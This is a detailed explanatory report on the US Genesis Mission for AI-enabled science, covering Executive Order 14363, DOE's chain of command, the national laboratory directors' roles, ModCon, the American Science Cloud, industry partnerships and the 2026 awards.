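# The Genesis Mission and the roles of the US national laboratory directors

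## What the November 2025 order set up and whom it put in charge

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363, "Launching the Genesis Mission". The Department of Energy (DOE) leads the programme, and the 17 national laboratories it funds and oversees do much of the work. The plan is to join the laboratories' supercomputers, data and experimental equipment into one system, train AI models on the data, and have scientists use those models to choose experiments, run simulations and interpret the results. Through an executive order, the President can direct how federal agencies use the powers and money they already have, but only Congress can give them more.

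### The laboratories and their directors

The oldest laboratories date from the Second World War, when the government set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to help develop the atomic bomb. The laboratories now study subjects ranging from particle physics and fusion to the power grid, and outside researchers compete for time on their large machines. Each laboratory has a steward office within DOE. The DOE Office of Science oversees ten of the 17, according to its *Office of Science National Laboratories*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees three: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Other DOE offices oversee the remaining four.

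Contractors run every laboratory except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal officials manage. Iowa State University runs Ames, for example, and the non-profit Battelle has run Pacific Northwest since the mid-1960s. The model comes from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. The government sets the research objectives and keeps controls over security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles day-to-day operations, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. The main attraction is staffing, because many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors, as Gallo (2026) explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* for the Congressional Research Service. At the ten laboratories under the Office of Science, DOE grades the contractor every year, and the grade determines the contractor's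 fee and can add years to the contract.

A laboratory director heads one laboratory and is usually employed by its contractor. DOE still has a say in who holds the job. Fermilab's *Key Personnel*, an appendix to that laboratory's contract, lists the director by name among the positions essential to the work. Directors therefore answer to both the contractor's board and DOE. This is clearest at the weapons laboratories. The National Academies' *The Structure of the Management Organizations that Govern the NNSA National Security* found that each of the three directors was also an officer of the company that held the contract, and answered to its board as well as to the head of NNSA and the Secretary of Energy. Kimberly Budil holds both posts at Lawrence Livermore. According to the Council on Competitiveness' *Dr. Kimberly S. Budil*, she leads more than 8,700 employees on a budget of about $3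 billion a year, and shares with the directors of Los Alamos and Sandia the annual duty of assessing the safety and effectiveness of the nuclear stockpile.

Directors have less freedom with money than those figures suggest. *Interim Report of the Commission* (Cohon, Glauthier and colleagues, 2015), which gave the first findings of a review that Congress had ordered, identified only one source of research money that directors could spend at their discretion. This was Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a fund for early-stage projects. Even there, the law required DOE to review each project, and there were 1,662 in fiscal 2014.

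People have long disagreed about how closely DOE should supervise the laboratories. Each one has a federal field office, and Gallo cites a 2013 report in which three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained that hundreds of site-office staff were second-guessing routine decisions. Cohon and colleagues wrote of "broken trust" between DOE and the laboratories. The case for supervision rests on episodes such as the one at Los Alamos in 2004, when mishandled classified data and a laser accident that partly blinded a student closed the laboratory for seven months, at a cost of $370 million. For Genesis, getting 17 separately managed institutions to share computers and data takes more central direction than DOE's critics would like, and probably faster approvals than DOE is used to giving.

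### From FASST to the order

DOE had proposed something similar under President Joe Biden. *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a plan to build AI systems for science, energy and national security across the same 17 laboratories. A bill in Congress would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, Utility Dive reported, but the initiative never got past planning, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In 2025 the Trump administration returned to AI-enabled science in its AI Action Plan. The budget law of July 2025 provided $150 million for DOE's scientific AI models and $115 million for AI at NNSA, according to Zhang (2025) in *Tax and Spending Megabill Boosts Private R&D, Defense, NASA*.

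### What the order requires

The text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), has seven sections. Section 1 compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, and section 2 establishes the mission and divides the leadership. The practical core is section 3, which instructs the Secretary of Energy to build and operate the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform). It is to provide six things, "to the maximum extent practicable":

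- computing power, from the laboratories' supercomputers and from secure cloud services, on a scale that can train large AI models and run simulations;
- AI frameworks for modelling and analysis, including AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps with little human direction, to explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate workflows;
- computational tools for prediction, simulation and the optimisation of designs;
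- foundation models for particular scientific fields, a foundation model being a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks;
- secure access to datasets, whether federal, open or proprietary, along with synthetic data that DOE's own computers generate;
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can run or assist.

These parts are meant to work as a loop. Data from past experiments train a model, an agent uses the model to propose the next experiment, a robotic laboratory carries it out, and the result is added to the data. Much of this already exists in pieces at different laboratories and on different networks, and the new element is connecting them.

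Section 4 requires the Secretary to list at least 20 national science and technology challenges for researchers to tackle using the Platform. DOE eventually chose 26. The list must cover fields including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. The President's science adviser then has 30 days to review the list and coordinate an expanded version with other agencies. Those agencies must use the Platform for research on the challenges, as far as their laws and budgets allow, and the Secretary must update the list every year.

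Counted from the day of signing, the Secretary's deadlines fall as follows.

| Date | Time after signing | What the Secretary must do |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | 60 days | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | 90 days | Identify the computing, storage and networking resources available to the mission, including those of industry partners |
| 24 March 2026 | 120 days | Identify a first set of data and models, and plan how to add datasets from other agencies, universities and companies |
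| 22 July 2026 | 240 days | Review the capacity of the laboratories and other federal facilities for robotic, AI-directed experiments and manufacturing |
| 21 August 2026 | 270 days | Seek to demonstrate a first working capability of the Platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | One year | Send the President the first yearly report |

Most of these deadlines are for a list, an inventory, a plan or a review. Only the August deadline concerns a working system, and its wording is the loosest. The Secretary must "seek to demonstrate" the capability for at least one of the 20 or more challenges, if funding is available.

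Section 5 sets the rules for outside partners. Companies and universities may join through cooperative research agreements, existing arrangements that let outsiders use laboratory facilities, or other contracts. The Secretary must write standard partnership agreements, including terms for sharing data and models, and a policy on who owns and may license the results, including inventions that arise from AI-directed experiments. Anyone from outside the government who uses the data, models or computers must meet uniform cybersecurity standards and comply with the rules on classified information, privacy and export control. The order also requires procedures for vetting and authorising every user to "the highest standards". Section 3 adds requirements for the Platform itself on supply-chain security and federal cybersecurity practice.

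The order sets no deadline for any of the partnership rules, though it does set one for the August demonstration. *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, warns that models trained on sensitive federal data could leak knowledge with military uses. It also objects that the order acknowledges the tension between security and openness without providing a framework to manage it. That is a fair reading, because the order requires policies but leaves their content to the Secretary.

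The order's security rules protect data, computers and access. Nothing in the order requires anyone to test the AI models themselves for errors or dangerous capabilities before scientists rely on them, though DOE can do so on its own initiative. The FASST bill did include such a provision. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025) records a September 2024 hearing at which Senator Joe Manchin said that the bill, which he had introduced with Senator Lisa Murkowski, would have the laboratories verify the safety of new large language models and set up a programme to evaluate risks.

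Section 6 requires a yearly report on the state of the Platform, the laboratories' progress in sharing computers, data and facilities, and who is using the system, including students. The report must also cover the results of the research and of the partnerships with companies, and any further legal authority or help from other agencies that the mission needs. It goes to the President through the science adviser and the White House budget office. The order does not require the Secretary to publish it or send it to Congress.

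The order commits no money either. The phrase "subject to available appropriations" occurs six times, section 7 applies the same condition to the whole order, and the only cost it assigns is that of publishing the order, which DOE bears. CSIS concludes that the mission has to use existing resources, and expects some to gain and others to lose, such as research programmes that give up funds to the Platform or scientists who lose computer time to it. The July 2025 budget law eased the shortage of money a little. Its section 50404, which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025) reproduces, had already told DOE to have the laboratories and industry clean up scientific data for AI, to start work on "self-improving" models, and to offer the models to researchers through an "American science cloud". DOE later drew on that law for its first Genesis awards. But the law's $150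 million was available only until 30 September 2026, less than six weeks after the deadline for a first working capability.

### The chain of command

The order splits the leadership between DOE and the White House. The Secretary of Energy implements the mission within DOE, sets its priorities and must bring the department's resources for it together on the Platform. When Trump signed the order, the secretary was Chris Wright, who had founded and run Liberty Energy, an oilfield company that specialises in hydraulic fracturing. The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has "general leadership" of the mission. He is responsible for coordinating the other agencies and issuing guidance that keeps the mission in line with national objectives. In practice DOE has the larger role, because it has the laboratories and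 their budgets.

The Secretary may assign a senior political appointee to oversee daily operations, and Wright chose Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, on the day of the signing. Gil came to the United States from Spain as an exchange student, earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and spent 22 years at IBM Research, where his team put a quantum computer on the cloud for public use in 2016. Gil (2025), in *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*, told a House committee that he had been the twelfth director of IBM Research. He had also chaired the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation. He signs as "Genesis Mission Director", a title that does not appear in the order.

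The order leaves in place a legal limit on Gil's authority. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, the Secretary is the only DOE official outside NNSA who can direct the employees of NNSA's contractors, apart from a special rule for intelligence work. Gil is outside NNSA, so he cannot give orders to the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and has to go through Wright or NNSA's administrator, at the time Brandon Williams. Congress has since reinforced this separation in the defence law for fiscal 2026, which restricts NNSA's AI spending to its nuclear security missions. Other programmes may still use NNSA's resources if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with that work, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*.

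The order does not mention the laboratory directors. The only "Director" in its text is the head of the White House budget office. The order refers repeatedly to the laboratories, as owners of supercomputers, hosts for research fellows, and sites whose robots the Secretary must review, but it assigns every duty to a federal official or agency. It left DOE to decide later what to ask of the directors. DOE assigns them work in the usual way, through the laboratories' contracts. The University of California's contract for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, requires the university to accomplish the "missions and programs assigned" by DOE, so the department needs no new power to put a laboratory to work on Genesis.

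### Where the doubling goal comes from

The order refers to a "dramatic acceleration" in AI development and use and to multiplying the return on taxpayers' investment in research, but it gives no number or date for either. It does not include the best-known goal associated with Genesis, doubling the productivity of American science in ten years, although CSIS and others attribute that goal to the order.

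In the press release *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the Department of Energy promised to double the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade. Gil repeated the goal in a letter to staff the same day (Department of Energy, 2025) and added in parentheses that the national laboratories would reach it in half the time, which means by about the end of 2030.

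Neither document defines productivity or impact, or gives a starting figure. Because the goal is not in the order, the Secretary has no duty to report on it each year. Section 6 requires the yearly report to cover publications, prototypes and "measurable scientific advances", but DOE could list many of these without showing whether each research dollar produced twice as much as before.

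## What the laboratory directors and their scientists were given to do

On 10 December 2025, 16 days after the signing, Gil testified about the mission before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, with all 17 laboratory directors sitting behind him. In his written testimony, he said that he and the directors "meet every week on the Genesis Mission" and gave the directors no other specific task. They met to discuss progress, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. DOE was also recruiting a programme management team to work with the directors and the department's own offices.

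DOE had not yet settled how to measure that progress. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that Gil offered the committee several possible measures: computing capacity for AI, the size and readiness of the datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. These all measure the tools, and none would show whether the laboratories had doubled their scientific productivity, as Gil had promised.

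It is unclear whether the weekly meetings continued through 2026. DOE's later descriptions of the mission focus on its technical teams and do not mention the meetings. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) reports that Gil stayed in charge and was still defending the mission's use of research money in November. In an interview for FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026), he accepted responsibility for the mission's success but said that at this scale "you just cannot micromanage people".

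### The five teams and their leaders

The Department of Energy divides the laboratories' work among five teams: data, infrastructure, models, challenges and partnerships. A technical leadership team coordinates them. Bremer's slides from Lawrence Livermore, *A National Security AI Platform*, listed that team's 17 members in early 2026.

| Team | Its work | Leaders and their laboratories |
|---|---|---|
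| Technical direction | Coordinates the other teams | Brian Spears (Lawrence Livermore), technical director; Rick Stevens (Argonne), deputy |
| Data | Prepares scientific data for use by AI | Dana Grisham (Sandia); Ana Kupresanin (Lawrence Berkeley) |
| Infrastructure | Connects and secures computers, software and facilities | Sarp Oral (Oak Ridge); Siva Rajamanickam (Sandia) |
| Models | Builds AI models and agents, and adapts those of companies | Court Corley (Pacific Northwest); Earl Lawrence (Los Alamos) |
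| Challenges | Applies the Platform to the challenges | Kevin Dixon (Sandia); Don Haynes (Los Alamos); Shantenu Jha (Princeton Plasma Physics); Chris Ritter (Idaho) |
| Partnerships | Works with companies, universities and other agencies | Mike Lang (Los Alamos); Daniel Ratner (SLAC) |
| Operations | Runs administration and communications | Jeff Hittinger and Cameron Cornell (Lawrence Livermore); Sara Prentice (Idaho) |

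None of the 17 is a laboratory director. Spears is a Distinguished Member of the Technical Staff at Livermore, where he previously led AI strategy and the modelling behind the laboratory's fusion ignition experiment, according to the Krell Institute's *Brian Spears*. Stevens is an associate laboratory director at Argonne, the rank below director. The operations staff are the closest match to the programme management team Gil had promised, though they come from the laboratories and DOE may have hired others.

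Nine of the 17 team leaders come from the three weapons laboratories, and every team has leaders from both a weapons laboratory and a laboratory outside NNSA. This mix probably helps with the legal limit on Gil's authority over NNSA's contractors, one of which employs Spears.

The structure lasted at least until July 2026. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's slides for a training course that month describe the same five teams, and the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Summit Agenda* (2026) lists Spears as technical director, with a slot to demonstrate the Platform on 22 July.

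Bremer set out the leadership team's ambitious timetable. The Platform would reach a minimum viable product, a first version with just enough features to use, in fiscal 2026. In fiscal 2027 it would run repeated cycles of experiment and analysis on its own, and in fiscal 2028 AI agents would operate whole facilities. The goals for fiscal 2028 include doubling scientific productivity. That fiscal year ends in September 2028, about two years before the date implied by Gil's promise.

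The challenges team started from existing material. DOE had collected 134 proposals for large AI projects in late 2024, while Biden was still President, according to the Livermore course slides. Reviewers reduced these to 33, then merged overlapping ones to leave 26 areas.

### The December 2025 awards

On the day of the hearing, DOE announced its first Genesis awards, worth more than $320 million. *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) divides them into four groups: the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), the American Science Cloud, 14 projects in robotics and automation, and 37 awards for preparing data and building models. Argonne received $30 million for ModCon, and four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud.

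Much of the rest went to research similar to what was already under way before Genesis. Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy, counts $78.8 million for institutes in an established DOE programme that develops mathematics and software for supercomputers. Zhang found that DOE had opened some of the competitions in 2024. The $320 million is therefore a poor measure of how much new work the order started.

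### How ModCon works

ModCon builds AI models and the tools that scientists need to make and test them. Stevens directs it and Corley is his deputy, and both also serve on the Genesis technical leadership team. In the upper of ModCon's two layers, 16 "seed" teams build models for particular fields, such as nuclear plant design at Idaho or the power grid at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory). Argonne scientists lead seven of the 16 teams, according to ModCon's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026).

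The lower layer consists of four core teams that serve all the others. In slides for a town hall in April 2026, ModCon (2026) described their work. One team surveys how laboratories already use AI, so that it can recommend methods to others, and had collected 144 examples. Another makes data easier to find and writes standard descriptions for it. By April, scientists could search eight catalogues covering petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A third drafts agreements with companies and between laboratories. The fourth and largest writes shared software, in six parts:

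- a framework for running thousands of AI models and agents at once, which Ian Foster of Argonne leads;
- agents that convert raw data into a form a model can load, under Shreyas Cholia of Berkeley;
- tests of accuracy, robustness and reproducibility, under Stefan Wild of Berkeley;
- models that reason across text, images and other kinds of data, under Sandeep Madireddy of Argonne;
- safety and security checks, under Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest;
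- "self-improving" models, under Ana Gainaru of Oak Ridge.

Foster's group has tested its framework on 2,048 nodes of Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, where an open language model processed 1.4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, in 35 minutes.

The software from Gainaru's group compares a model's predictions with new measurements. When the two diverge, for instance because an instrument has changed, the software triggers further training on the new data. This keeps a specialised model up to date, but it is much more modest than the phrase "self-improving" suggests, because the AI system does not redesign itself. The software existed by April, but the group was still working on large-scale deployment.

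The order requires no one to test the models, a gap that Hodas's group partly fills. Its first agent reads a model's code, training method and weights (the numbers the model learns in training) and compiles a file on it. Other agents use the file to estimate how uncertain the model's answers are, look for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, suggest defences and help explain the outputs. The scientists receive a report with recommended actions. When ModCon asked teams which tasks they most wanted AI research to address, five named adversarial evaluation, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. But ModCon presents the group's checks as help for the scientists, and the town hall slides do not require a model to pass them before it is used.

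A Genesis working meeting on AI agents proposed matching the controls to the risk. Its recommendations, which appear in the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory course slides, set four levels. An agent that searches the literature needs a log of its actions, a spending cap and a list of permitted tools. One that runs a series of simulations also needs people to review its plan and approve expensive steps. An agent that does repeated routine work needs fixed software versions and regular tests. At the highest level, where an agent controls physical equipment, the meeting recommended a fixed protocol, minimal access rights, independent monitoring and a kill switch. It also recommended giving agents more autonomy only as evidence of their reliability builds up. These recommendations are sensible for the robotic laboratories that the order envisages, but they are not binding.

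### How the American Science Cloud works

ModCon delivers its tools through the American Science Cloud, a shared service led by Oak Ridge. Georgia Tourassi, an associate laboratory director at Oak Ridge, runs the cloud project. One of her two deputies is Inder Monga of Lawrence Berkeley, who heads ESnet, the network that connects the laboratories. The project links machines at their existing sites. Monga explained in ESnet's *Q&A* (2026) that this was necessary because the 17 laboratories and 28 user facilities already had a fast network but required dozens of different login systems and interfaces.

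The cloud's bottom layer consists of physical resources, namely supercomputers at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley, the laboratories' data stores, and commercial cloud services. The next layer gives software a uniform way to use storage and computing at any of these sites, with secure areas for sensitive data. The services above that let scientists find and move data, look up existing models, and train or run a model on a large machine. The top layer is a common programming interface through which a person or an AI agent can request any of these services. An identity and access control system applies to every layer.

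Bard (2026), the project's product manager, gave an example in *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)*. A scientist registers a dataset, searches for similar ones, picks an existing model as a starting point and asks the system to train it. The system checks what the scientist may use, finds a site with free capacity, copies the data there, starts the job and records what happened. Without the system, the scientist would have to arrange each step separately with each laboratory.

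The same services can steer an experiment while it is running. At Berkeley's Advanced Light Source, which produces intense X-rays for studying materials, data can go straight to a supercomputer and the analysis can return in time to guide the next measurement. Lee, writing for the facility about its own work, reports that some analysis now takes minutes instead of months, and credits the AI tools rather than the cloud.

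The hardest problem may be creating a single login for several supercomputing sites, which Bard planned to have working within three months of the October 2025 start. In July 2026 Monga still described the dozens of separate systems in the present tense. Bard attributes many of the difficulties to policy and governance rather than technology, which makes sense because one laboratory has to trust another's decision about who may use its machines. DOE launched the cloud that summer anyway, with access for 342 organisations in the first funding round, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026).

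### From the order to Oak Ridge

The cloud also shows how a requirement in the order reaches a laboratory. Section 3 requires the Secretary to provide computing power from the laboratories' supercomputers and from cloud services. Wright handed daily control of the mission to Gil. Within the technical leadership team, Oral and Rajamanickam lead on infrastructure, which includes shared computing. Oral is also the chief technology officer of the American Science Cloud, so he helps decide what the Platform needs and helps design the service that supplies it. At Oak Ridge, he works on the cloud under Tourassi.

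DOE's Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme, part of the Office of Science, funds the cloud, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery*. Spears and his colleagues therefore coordinate the project without controlling its budget.

Oak Ridge dates the project from 1 October 2025, almost eight weeks before Trump signed the order. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputing, points out that Genesis then adopted the cloud as its infrastructure. The order gave the existing project a larger purpose and a tighter deadline.

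### How the Platform work is spread across the laboratories

Twelve of the 17 laboratories supply computers, data systems or other infrastructure to the cloud, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*. The table lists these contributions alongside each laboratory's part in ModCon.

| Laboratory | Part in the American Science Cloud | Part in ModCon |
|---|---|---|
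| Ames | Not an infrastructure partner | Member of the team on scientific workflows |
| Argonne | Supercomputers; leads AI services | Leads the consortium and seven seed teams |
| Brookhaven | Scientific computing and data facilities | Members of several core teams |
| Fermilab | Data platform for particle physics; chairs the science council | Seed team on microelectronics for extreme environments |
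| Idaho | Engineering data warehouse | Seed team on nuclear power; co-leads data and partnerships |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Supercomputers and the ESnet network | Seed teams on light sources and accelerators; leads evaluation |
| Lawrence Livermore | Not an infrastructure partner | No leading role |
| Los Alamos | Not an infrastructure partner | No leading role |
| National Energy Technology | Energy data exchange | Member of the data team |
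| National Laboratory of the Rockies | Emulator for energy systems | Seed team on the power grid; co-leads data |
| Oak Ridge | Leads the project; supercomputers | Seed team on quantum magnets; leads self-improving models |
| Pacific Northwest | Computing centre | Deputy director; seed team on biology; leads safety |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | AI computing system | Seed team on fusion |
| Sandia | Not an infrastructure partner | No leading role |
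| Savannah River | Not an infrastructure partner | Member of the data team |
| SLAC | Data facility | Seed team on catalysis; co-leads partnerships |
| Thomas Jefferson | High Performance Data Facility, with Berkeley | Co-leads data |

The weapons laboratories hold more than half the posts on the technical leadership team but have little visible role in the two projects the Office of Science funds. NNSA pays for its own teams to work on the Platform. Los Alamos and Sandia also do Genesis research, and Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* that they will lead 13 of the projects DOE chose in 2026.

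### What this leaves to the directors

Stephen Streiffer, the director of Oak Ridge, holds no post in the chain from Wright to the American Science Cloud, but Tourassi and Oral work for his laboratory and the cloud depends on its supercomputers. Other directors are in much the same position. They can affect how quickly Genesis moves by deciding which scientists to release from other work and how much access to give outsiders. They can also start projects at their own laboratories. In February 2026 John Hill, then Brookhaven's interim director, said that his laboratory was using data from its particle accelerators to build a prototype of the full Platform and that he expected it to be ready within a few months (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*).

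The directors also have a role in contracts, where the mission has removed some obstacles. By April 2026 all 17 laboratories had agreed on a framework for working as a "virtual lab", according to ModCon's town hall slides. ModCon had also written a master scope of work, a general description of Genesis projects that lets laboratories make agreements with domestic partners without approval from their DOE site offices. This addresses, for Genesis at least, the old complaint that site offices second-guess routine decisions. The laboratories still had to start using the master scope and sign the agreement for the Genesis Mission Consortium, the membership body for outside partners.

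Directors also keep their discretionary research funds, within the limits that Congress and DOE set, and some laboratories are making their own investments. Pacific Northwest is investing in trustworthy autonomous systems and assembling a "pit crew" of specialists in automated experiments, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Enters a Storming Phase Under the Genesis Mission*.

The directors' most visible job has been to speak for the mission. At the July summit, Streiffer told reporters how Oak Ridge uses AI to design fusion power plants, and Johney Green, Savannah River's director, described using it to turn nuclear waste into glass with less downtime. Paul Kearns, Argonne's director, welcomed his laboratory's project awards in a statement reprinted in 01net's *Argonne to lead AI research projects*.

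## Companies, projects and money in the first year

On 18 December 2025, eight days after announcing its first awards, DOE signed memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the chip maker NVIDIA. Such a memorandum usually records what two parties intend to do together, without obliging either to pay for or supply anything. Binding terms on what a company will give or get come later, in contracts such as the cooperative research agreements that the order lists.

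Broadly, the companies have AI models, chips and cloud computing, while DOE has decades of experimental data, large instruments and the scientists who understand both. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that the benefit to the public depends on how DOE structures the exchange. Federally funded scientists could use private computers and learn from industry, or DOE could end up just giving companies money, data and expertise.

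Industry partners had committed a combined $2.5 billion by November 2026, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The contributions include computing time, access to models, and tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their services. The total therefore depends partly on how the companies price those services. Contributions like these cannot pay scientists' salaries or fund accelerator repairs.

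### The supercomputers

The largest joint projects with industry are supercomputers. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) list three AI machines built through partnerships: Lux at Oak Ridge, with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne, with Oracle and NVIDIA. The slides also list two general scientific machines, Discovery at Oak Ridge and Doudna at Lawrence Berkeley. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is building Discovery with AMD chips to follow Oak Ridge's current system, Frontier, and Dell is building Doudna with NVIDIA chips to follow Lawrence Berkeley's current system, Perlmutter.

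Scientists who win Genesis awards get time on computers at DOE and partner facilities. Others can apply for time on DOE's supercomputers through its long-standing allocation programmes.

The laboratories announced in autumn 2025 that Lux and Equinox would start operating in 2026. It is unclear whether either was running by December. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that in April DOE was still seeking money to operate Lux, Equinox and Solstice and to upgrade the laboratories' infrastructure for them. Congress had not provided the money.

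### The Consortium

DOE launched the Consortium in February 2026 as a standing arrangement for outside partners. Members are expected to contribute "computing power, AI tokens, technical expertise, or in-kind support", IFP reports, and in return they get access to DOE's data, expertise and facilities. According to DOE's slides, the Consortium is also meant to match members with one another and with outsiders so that they can apply for funding together. The larger Genesis grants require teams that combine a national laboratory, a company and a university or other non-profit.

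The Consortium grew from about 40 members in July to about 70 by November. Gil told Wilkinson he was "impressed and surprised" by its scale.

### Twenty-six challenges

The challenges DOE chose early in 2026 fall into three groups: energy, discovery science and national security. According to IFP's summary, they include commercial fusion, predicting water supplies and digitising old nuclear records.

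Some challenges have numerical targets. The nuclear energy challenge is to develop reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. The quantum computing challenge is to build the first scientifically useful quantum computer that is fault-tolerant, meaning that it keeps working correctly when its components make errors. Wright told Congress that DOE wanted to demonstrate a "scientifically relevant" quantum computer by 2028. Other challenges have no comparable figure or date.

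IFP objects to the order's comparison of Genesis to the Manhattan Project, because the Manhattan Project had one goal and Genesis has 26. Part of its concern is that Congress is more likely to fund a few results that voters can understand. IFP also sees two different jobs in the mission, solving these 26 challenges and building a general platform for scientists. Using AI to speed up nuclear cleanup, for example, requires Savannah River's specialists and data, while the platform requires DOE to connect data, computers and robotic laboratories across the whole system. Doing both at once would stretch the department, so IFP recommends that DOE decide which comes first and, if it is the challenges, choose a handful with measurable outcomes.

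The call for proposals added to the confusion by listing 21 priority areas that only partly match the 26 challenges. IFP concedes that a shorter list would draw complaints from the laboratories that lost out and from their representatives in Congress.

DOE has not answered this objection directly, but its April fact sheet, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026), suggests a possible answer. It describes the challenges as "stress tests" for the Platform, intended to cut the time needed to solve problems "from years to months". On this view, the mission has one goal, the Platform, and the 26 challenges test whether it works. That is a good reason for the challenges to vary, since a system that helps only fusion researchers would not meet the order's requirements. But this view does not explain what would count as passing each test, which is the part of IFP's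 criticism that matters most to anyone deciding whether to fund the mission.

### The call for proposals and the partnership with Japan

DOE opened a $293 million competition on 17 March 2026. Six of its offices took part, including those for science, nuclear energy and environmental cleanup, according to the official notice, *The Genesis Mission: Transforming Science and Energy with AI*. Phase I awards give a team $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to try out an idea. Phase II awards pay $6 million to $15 million over three years.

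DOE received more than 5,000 proposals. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said this was a DOE record, about two and a half times the previous one. The number shows how much scientists wanted the money, but it is weaker evidence that they favoured the mission's approach, because the administration was proposing deep cuts to other research funding at the time.

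In June, while reviewers were considering the proposals, DOE and two Japanese ministries announced a $1 billion research partnership, the mission's first with another country. It covers robotic laboratories, quantum information science, materials, fusion, biotechnology and particle physics, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking organisation for government contractors. Joint teams from DOE's laboratories and Japanese institutions are to do the research, starting with laboratory systems that combine AI and robotics.

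### The July summit and the October awards

The Department of Energy announced the winners at a summit on 22 July 2026. Its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The first awards, in December 2025, had gone largely to the laboratories, so this round spread the work much more widely. Companies lead few projects but made up 157 of the 342 participating institutions, outnumbering universities. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories took part in at least one project. Brookhaven leads seven Phase I projects and contributes to 30 more, according to its *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026).

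Selection did not guarantee any money. DOE still had to negotiate terms with each team and could withdraw an offer for any reason.

On 8 October DOE added 12 Phase II awards, worth $159 million in total, and six Phase I awards. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) includes these projects among the larger grants:

- Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin, a detailed computer model, of its SPARC fusion device in order to simulate and improve its operation.
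- The University of California San Diego will make a database of RNA structures five times larger, so that models trained on it can help in engineering crops and microbes.
- Fermilab will use AI to design microchips for space and for places with high radiation or extreme cold.
- Lawrence Berkeley will develop shared software that can design and run particle accelerators autonomously.

The October announcement calls the technology "Super Intelligence" where the July one called it AI, but the projects it describes are similar.

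These two rounds explain most of the conflicting project counts. DOE itself rounded July's 278 projects to "nearly 300". It gives a first-year total of 297, which is one more than 278 and 18 combined, and does not explain the difference. If there were just over 5,000 proposals, as Gil said, about 6% succeeded.

The 12 Phase II awards and one unusually large nuclear project total $219 million. If all the other projects are Phase I awards, they add at least $140 million, for a sum of about $360 million. That is well above the $293 million in the call, so some of the funding probably comes from later budgets or from outside the competition.

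Most of this research has barely begun. A nine-month project selected in late July could not finish before spring 2027, but under the notice, Phase I teams that want a Phase II award must apply by 17 December 2026, less than five months after the summit, so DOE will be choosing which ideas to expand before their first trials are complete.

### The nuclear project

The largest project chosen in July is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster, make them safer and reduce their operating costs. Its funding is four times the upper limit for a Phase II award. The project appears to be Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory leads.

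The nuclear challenge builds on Idaho's research on digital twins, which are computer models of physical systems such as reactors. Engineers can test a change to a reactor on the model before they build it, and once a plant is running they can compare the model's predictions with instrument readings. AI can speed up slow steps such as running simulations.

Prometheus is also a good test of IFP's argument because its challenge has explicit targets. In three years DOE should be able to report whether design schedules became shorter and by how much. The cost target will take longer to check, since a new plant has to run for some time before its operating costs are known. Faster design would shorten only the design part of the overall schedule.

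### What the $5 billion includes

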